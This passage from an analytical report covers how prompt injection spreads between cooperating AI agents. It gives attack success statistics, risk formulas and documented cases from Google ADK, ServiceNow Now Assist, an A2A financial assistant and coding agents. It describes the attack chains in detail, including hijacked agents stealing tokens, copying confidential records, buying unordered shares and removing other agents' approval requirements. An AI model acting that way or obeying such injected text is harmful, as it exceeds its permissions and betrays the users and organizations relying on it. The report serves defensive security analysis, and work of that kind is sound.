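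| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios the stronger attacker beat at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The attacker's effect is clearest with Sonnet 5, where the attack success rate rose about 65-fold even though the model, the scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same. The probes made individual attempts less likely to succeed, but over 200 attempts the attacker still got through in nearly every scenario.

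All the successful attacks in Fable 5.1's row were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a safety classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity. This happened with about 64% of requests in the test without probes. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed many of the requests, and Gray Swan had probably trained the attacker against earlier models, as it did with the original version. A designer who chooses Fable 5.1 for every agent in a team could also still have Opus 4.8 reading the hostile text.

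Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because that attacker was trained on the same scenarios used to evaluate the models. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect, so the 57% rate is not a forecast. Attacks succeeded much less often outside coding. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer screen, the original attacker succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts.

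New attacks can also reveal weaknesses that existing benchmarks miss. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on long office tasks, includes successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, says it knows of no other benchmark with successful attacks on that model.

### How a small rate adds up

The formula behind the OMNI-LEAK estimates, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also applies here, with *p* as the probability that one hostile text compromises an agent and *n* as the number of independent attempts. Suppose a team reads one hostile text a day and *p* is 0.1%, Fable 5.1's rate on the fixed benchmark. The probability of at least one compromise in a year is

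1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

With ten hostile texts a day, it is about 97%.

Attempts are independent when the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Real attempts often aren't independent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200.

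The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Eleven out of 14 is 78.6%, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios. So all 200 attempts probably failed in three scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others.

The same pattern appears, more weakly, in the fixed benchmark. If attempts were independent, Opus 5's success rate of 0.4% for one attempt would imply 5.8% for 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 4.8%. For Fable 5, the same calculation gives 8.6%, and the measured rate was 6.5%.

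An average can therefore mislead a company, because its own system may resemble a scenario that never fails or one that fails almost immediately. The formula also assumes that *p* stays constant. If the attacker learns from each failure, *p* rises and the formula understates the risk.

### Teams built on one model

Agents that run on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models. On the Claude and GPT models, these attacks worked again at least half the time, even though new attacks rarely succeeded.

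An attack that has to fool two agents in turn succeeds more often if the same texts tend to fool both. Suppose hostile texts fool a worker 1% of the time and an orchestrator 1% of the time. If these failures were independent, both agents would be fooled once in 10,000 attempts. But if the orchestrator runs on the same model and follows half of the texts that fooled the worker, the attack succeeds once in 200 attempts, which is 50 times as often. The true share could be higher or lower than half, because the orchestrator reads the text in a different context and often in the worker's words. In OMNI-LEAK, a paraphrase fooled an orchestrator whose model could recognize the original.

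The effect is different when several agents read the same text separately. Suppose five workers open the same hostile page, and each has a 1% chance of following it. If their responses are independent, the chance that at least one follows it is 4.9%, and the chance that all five do is almost zero. If either all of them follow it or none do, both chances are 1%. A shared weakness therefore makes compromises rarer but larger. It can also lead to the compromise of agents that have no links to each other, which changing the topology wouldn't prevent.

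Using different models in a team gives only partial protection, and it helps more against attacks that fool only weak models than against those that can fool the strongest. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5.

### The rate at which topology would stop mattering

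More resistant models reduce the likelihood of a compromise, while permissions and connections determine how much damage it does. A company can estimate in money the point at which topology stops mattering. Let *N* be the number of hostile texts a team reads in a year, *p* the probability that each causes a compromise, and *D* the extra damage per compromise under the riskier topology. If the safer topology costs *C* more per year to run, it isn't worth the expense when

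*N* × *p* × *D* < *C*

Suppose that in a year a team reads 365 hostile texts and the safer topology costs an extra $10,000. If the riskier topology adds $10,000 of damage per compromise, perhaps in wasted work, topology stops mattering once *p* is below 1 in 365. If it adds $1 million, because an attacker could steal a customer database, *p* has to be below 1 in 36,500. A rate of 0.1% is low enough in the first case but more than 30 times too high in the second. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss would need an even lower rate, because this calculation uses only average losses.

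The formula also assumes that *p* is the same in both topologies, and no published experiment provides a reliable value for *D*. How much topology matters depends heavily on permissions, since *D* is small if none of the agents can do much harm. Better models may already make topology unimportant for a team that summarizes public web pages, but probably not for one that can read private records and send them out.

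It would also be hard to show that a model's rate is low enough. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 36,500, a tester would need about 110,000 independent attempts with no successes, preferably by attackers who adapt. The competition included about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. Even if the 2,826 attacks that Fable 5.1 resisted were independent and representative, they would rule out only rates above about 1 in 940.

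## What documented incidents and disclosures show

Experiments can measure how often an attack works, but only on the systems researchers chose to test. Security disclosures rarely give such rates, but they show how companies connect their agents in practice and what access those agents have. An attack with a known victim is the best evidence that injections cause harm. A demonstration on a real product shows only that the attack path existed, and a laboratory test shows that it could exist in a similar system.

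Incident databases can list researchers' demonstrations alongside real attacks. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry in its public AI incident monitor, records a demonstration by security researchers and names no victim. None of the multi-agent cases below has a known victim either.

### Google's triage agent and the maintainers' agents

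The OECD entry is about the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, a toolkit for building agents. Lisichkin (2026), who works for the security company Pillar Security, explains in *I'll Just Call You* how one of the repository's AI agents could start another that outsiders weren't supposed to reach.

Google ran a triage agent that read incoming pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, and could label and comment on them. Anyone can submit a pull request, so this agent regularly read text from strangers. Two more powerful agents, one that reviewed code and one that carried out free-form requests, started only when a project member or another trusted user asked for them in a comment.

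The triage agent posted its comments from an ordinary user account with the status of a trusted collaborator. If a hostile pull request got it to write a comment addressed to one of the powerful agents, that agent would start and take the comment as its instructions. Lisichkin tested this attack, another example of boundary laundering, on a replica of the repository. The triage agent ignored his first attempts but complied once he made the request look like a normal step in the project's review process.

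Lisichkin ran the full attack only on the replica, though he calls it the first practical case of one agent attacking another in a real production system. The security company AppOmni had already shown one agent recruiting another on a commercial product in 2025. The first step of Lisichkin's attack worked on the live repository, where a different researcher had made the triage agent print a harmless marker. Lisichkin also sent Google a log of injection attempts by other outsiders.

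Google intended the powerful agents to use only a limited set of GitHub functions. But nobody had restricted the free-form agent's built-in tools, so it could also run commands on its temporary machine and read the access token stored there. Anyone with the token could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and approve changes from an automated account, though they couldn't add code to the repository. An attacker could use these permissions to make it look as if a maintainer had requested a review of a malicious change and an agent had approved it.

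A person would still have had to merge the change. Google paid no reward because its program excludes attacks that depend on deceiving someone, but it credited Lisichkin and hardened the repository. The need for a human merge made the attack less severe, but it was a weaker safeguard than it sounds because the forged review was meant to mislead the person doing the merging.

### A second route in the same repository

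Over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added two more automated jobs to the repository. An analysis agent ran whenever an outsider opened a pull request or an issue, such as a bug report. A fixing agent wrote code to resolve an issue, but only after a trusted user requested it in a comment. Because the analysis agent used the same collaborator account as the triage agent, a hostile issue could lead the analysis agent to post the comment that started the fixing agent.

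Both jobs ran the same software, which was supposed to let the agent use only two command-line programs. Lisichkin found several ways around this limit that let an attacker run any command. The fixing agent's machine held the collaborator account's long-lived token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud account. He ended his demonstration by stealing the token.

Lisichkin couldn't tell whether the token would have let an attacker change the main version of the code. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. Google judged the impact smaller than it first appeared, because code goes through another internal import and review before it reaches Google's codebase. By July 2, 2026, the vulnerable jobs were gone, but the account's token still had broad permissions.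 Google confirmed on July 21 that it had fixed the problem.

The attacker may not have needed the fixing agent. The analysis agent's machine ran the same flawed software and also held the account token and the cloud credentials, so the attacker could probably have stolen them there without the injection spreading to another agent.

### ServiceNow's agents that find each other

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can call on each other even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. A background component delegates parts of a task, and another, called the Orchestrator, looks for a suitable agent for each part. The Orchestrator can choose only agents that are on the same team and marked as discoverable. But by default, ServiceNow makes published agents discoverable and puts those on the same channel into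 one team, often without the customer realizing it.

AppOmni tested this with two of the product's standard agents, which it made available only to an administrator. One could read and summarize support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. The attacker used a low-privilege account, which could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, to write a hostile instruction into a ticket.

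When the administrator had the ticket agent process that ticket, the agent followed the instruction but couldn't complete it alone, so the system brought in the record agent, which copied a confidential ticket's contents into the attacker's own ticket. In other tests, the agents gave the attacker's account the administrator role and emailed records outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

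The agents could do all this because by default they run with the privileges of the user who started the conversation. OMNI-LEAK exploited the same weakness. AppOmni gives no success rate and doesn't estimate how many customers had a vulnerable setup, so its tests can't show how likely the attack would be at a typical company.

Nothing stopped the attack in these tests. AppOmni found that the attack works only when the agents' tools run without supervision, and recommends that users approve each change to a record and each email. It also recommends limiting each team to the agents needed for one task, so that a hijacked ticket agent can't reach a more powerful one.

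ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. According to The Hacker News (2025), Aaron Costello, who did the research, found the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". His concern has some merit, because a company that installs every security update would still have the risky defaults. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it also has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

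### Hostile agents from outside the company

Google and ServiceNow's customers control all the agents in their systems. A2A also connects agents that belong to different organizations, and one of those agents may be hostile from the start. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this with two agents of its own. One, a financial assistant, could see a user's portfolio and buy shares. It passed questions about market news to the other, a remote research assistant that the attacker controlled.

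Agents using A2A can exchange several messages before a task is finished. The research assistant asked harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another test, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. The user still received the expected news summary. In the test where data leaked, the financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer, and an ordinary chat window would probably show none of them.

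Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen anyone use the attack. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. It mainly recommends that users approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence. It also recommends cryptographically signed identity cards for agents, but acknowledges that a signature won't help if someone takes over a trusted agent.

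The two agents communicated as peers, but the attack resembles one by a worker on an orchestrator. The financial assistant delegated a task, and the agent that received it used its replies to take control of the assistant.

*Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes attacks on systems that use both A2A and MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools. The attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between components to gain powers available only through the other. In one scenario, an attacker gains access through MCP, then uses an agent's ability to delegate tasks over A2A. According to the paper, existing defenses miss these attacks because each protocol's security model is based on the assumption that the protocol operates alone.

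The press covered the idea in October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, attributes the term "protocol pivoting" to the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin and describes vulnerabilities in two products. One, in Google's MCP Toolbox, could make the server contact internal or outside addresses. Google rated its severity 8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0. The other, in a data-export tool from the security company Rapid7, was rated 2.7 and allowed an attacker to insert data into a query.

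Both are conventional software flaws in servers that agents use as tools. They could increase the damage a hijacked agent does, but neither involves one agent instructing another. They are therefore weaker evidence than AppOmni's tests on ServiceNow that injections spread between agents.

### Coding agents on the same computer

An injection can also spread between agents that never exchange a message. Programmers sometimes run several coding agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, on one computer. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an injection could lead one of these agents to change another's settings (summarized in Willison, 2025, *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*).

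Rehberger had shown that an injection could get Copilot to edit its own settings so that it no longer needed the user's approval. Some developers responded by preventing agents from changing their own settings, but this doesn't help if a different agent can change them. A hijacked agent could remove another agent's restrictions, and that agent could then remove the first agent's restrictions. Rehberger wrote in September 2025 that the attack was possible with current tools and default settings and was "not well mitigated across the board".

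Willison responded that he should run such agents in a locked-down container. This would protect the rest of the computer, but two agents in the same container could still change each other's settings. To prevent that, each agent would need its own container, or the settings files would have to be inaccessible to the agents.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases in which one agent gave an attacker access to another's powers.

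| Case | Agent exposed first | Topology | Authority gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, maintainers' agents | Triage agent that reads pull requests | No planned link, but one agent's comments could start another | Running commands, editing comments and approving changes | Worked in a replica, but a person still had to merge; Google hardened the repository |
| Google ADK, fixing agent | Analysis agent that reads issues and pull requests | No planned link, but one agent's comments could start another | The collaborator account's token and cloud credentials | Token stolen in a demonstration; Google fixed the problem |
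| ServiceNow Now Assist | Agent that reads support tickets | Similar to a star, with automatic discovery of other agents | The administrator's access to records | Confidential ticket copied to the attacker in a test; ServiceNow updated its documentation |
| A2A financial assistant | Remote research assistant, hostile from the start | Two peers | The user's data and the power to buy shares | Data leaked and shares bought in a laboratory test |
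| Coding agents | Whichever agent reads the injection | No link, but shared access to settings files | Actions without the user's approval | Possible with default settings in September 2025 |

In the Google and ServiceNow cases, the attack entered through an agent that did routine work and read text from people with few privileges. This supports the view that one exposed worker is enough. No case began with a compromised orchestrator. ServiceNow's Orchestrator found the more powerful agent for the attacker, but only by doing its normal job, so the case doesn't show how much more an attacker could do by controlling it.

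The links between agents clearly mattered, since the attack on the maintainers' agents would have failed if the triage agent's comments couldn't start those agents. But two of the links in the table, a comment thread and a settings file, would be missing from most diagrams of who may message whom, so a designer choosing between a star and a mesh could easily overlook them. None of these researchers tried the same attack on a different topology, so the cases can't show whether peer-to-peer systems spread an attack further than orchestrated ones.

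The damage depended mainly on permissions. A comment from the same collaborator account could start an agent with a fairly weak token or one with cloud credentials on its machine. In ServiceNow, the harm depended on what the administrator was allowed to do and which tools the team's agents had. AppOmni similarly concludes that the agents' tools determine the possible impact.

The spread of the attacks also depended on which messages the agents trusted. Lisichkin points out that each part of Google's system was defensible on its own, including a public triage agent and a review agent reserved for maintainers. The weakness was that the powerful agents accepted any comment from a collaborator's account, even if a stranger had manipulated an agent into writing it. He recommends giving agents their own limited accounts instead of human ones, and letting an agent start a more powerful one only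 after a check that an injection can't forge. Either measure could have stopped the spread at Google, whereas tokens with narrower permissions would only have reduced the damage.

### Injections found on the web

The cases don't show how often people attempt such attacks. In the largest measurement (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, crawled in October 2025, for almost 4,000 known injection phrases. After removing tutorials, news articles and other false matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

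This is about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened pages at random would have to read about 45 million a year to encounter one injection a day on average. Real agents don't browse at random, though, and an attacker would put the text where a particular agent is likely to find it.

Adding results from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table lists the injections by purpose, and some count under more than one.

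| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or degrading its output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replacing the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Most of this is a conflict between websites and the bots that collect their content. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections, and the most common one was just a request for random numbers. Another 20% were in job postings and similar listings, and 1.4% were in comments and other user contributions. Of the 13 injections aimed at stealing data, nine targeted the AI's system instructions and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 were meant to make an agent run a command, sometimes a destructive one.

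Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow these injections. They gave 13 models the pages containing 100 of the injections, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. In six cases, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

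These tests cover only the first step of an attack. The models were writing summaries, not acting as full agents, so the 1.6% does not measure how often attacks cause harm. The figure also somewhat overstates the models' resistance, because many runs failed on pages too long for the model to process.

Injections worked in 3.9% of runs when the model received plain text, but in only 1.1% when it received a snapshot that preserved the page's structure. Khodayari and colleagues think the structure helps because it reveals that the page's owner had hidden the injected text from human readers. If a worker agent extracts the plain text and passes it on, the next agent doesn't get that clue. The SQL agent's paraphrase in OMNI-LEAK had a similar effect.

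Google also studied injections on the public web and found that most apparent ones were harmless, such as examples in research papers and security articles. The genuine ones included pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the number of attacks could still be small.

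Google's researchers did not observe "significant amounts of advanced attacks", according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, and concluded that attackers had not yet used the techniques published in 2025 on a large scale. This may be changing. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Proofpoint found criminals selling injection tools by subscription on closed forums. Such sales show that criminals are preparing attacks, but not that the tools work or have caused anyone to lose data.

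The web figures are probably too low. A search for known English phrases misses injections that are disguised or in other languages, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues and Google largely missed social media. More importantly for teams of agents, the hostile text in the Google and ServiceNow cases was in pull requests, issues and support tickets. A public crawl doesn't reach a company's internal tickets, so a low rate on websites doesn't show that injections are rare in those tickets.

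### Why there may be victims that nobody knows about

Researchers choose what to test and mostly publish attacks that worked, and many of them work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a laboratory study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, files and persistent memory. The study documents eleven cases, including leaks of sensitive information and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. It shows that determined testers can find many kinds of failure, but it doesn't measure how often each occurs in normal use.

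We can't use the number of disclosures to compare orchestrator and peer-to-peer systems without knowing how many of each exist. Suppose companies run 1,000 orchestrator systems and 50 peer-to-peer systems, and researchers find an injection that spreads in ten of each. That would be 1% of the orchestrator systems and 20% of the peer-to-peer systems.

Vendors' policies also affect what becomes public. If a vendor considers a behavior intended, it may not issue a security notice. If a bug bounty program excludes attacks that depend on deceiving a person, researchers have less reason to study them. An attack that spreads through several agents and ends by misleading a human reviewer may therefore go unreported more often than a conventional software flaw.

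A victim might not recognize the attack either. In the ServiceNow case, the agents acted with an administrator's privileges, so a basic access log might show only an administrator opening a confidential ticket. In the attack on Google maintainers' agents, the attacker could have edited the comments that an investigator would later read.

To trace how an injection spread, a company would need a record of what each agent read, what it passed on and which tools it then used. AppOmni recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agents used, which could reveal that a request to summarize a ticket ended in a change to someone's permissions. If the company recorded only the last agent's actions, it might blame that agent for a mistake and never find the ticket where the attack began.
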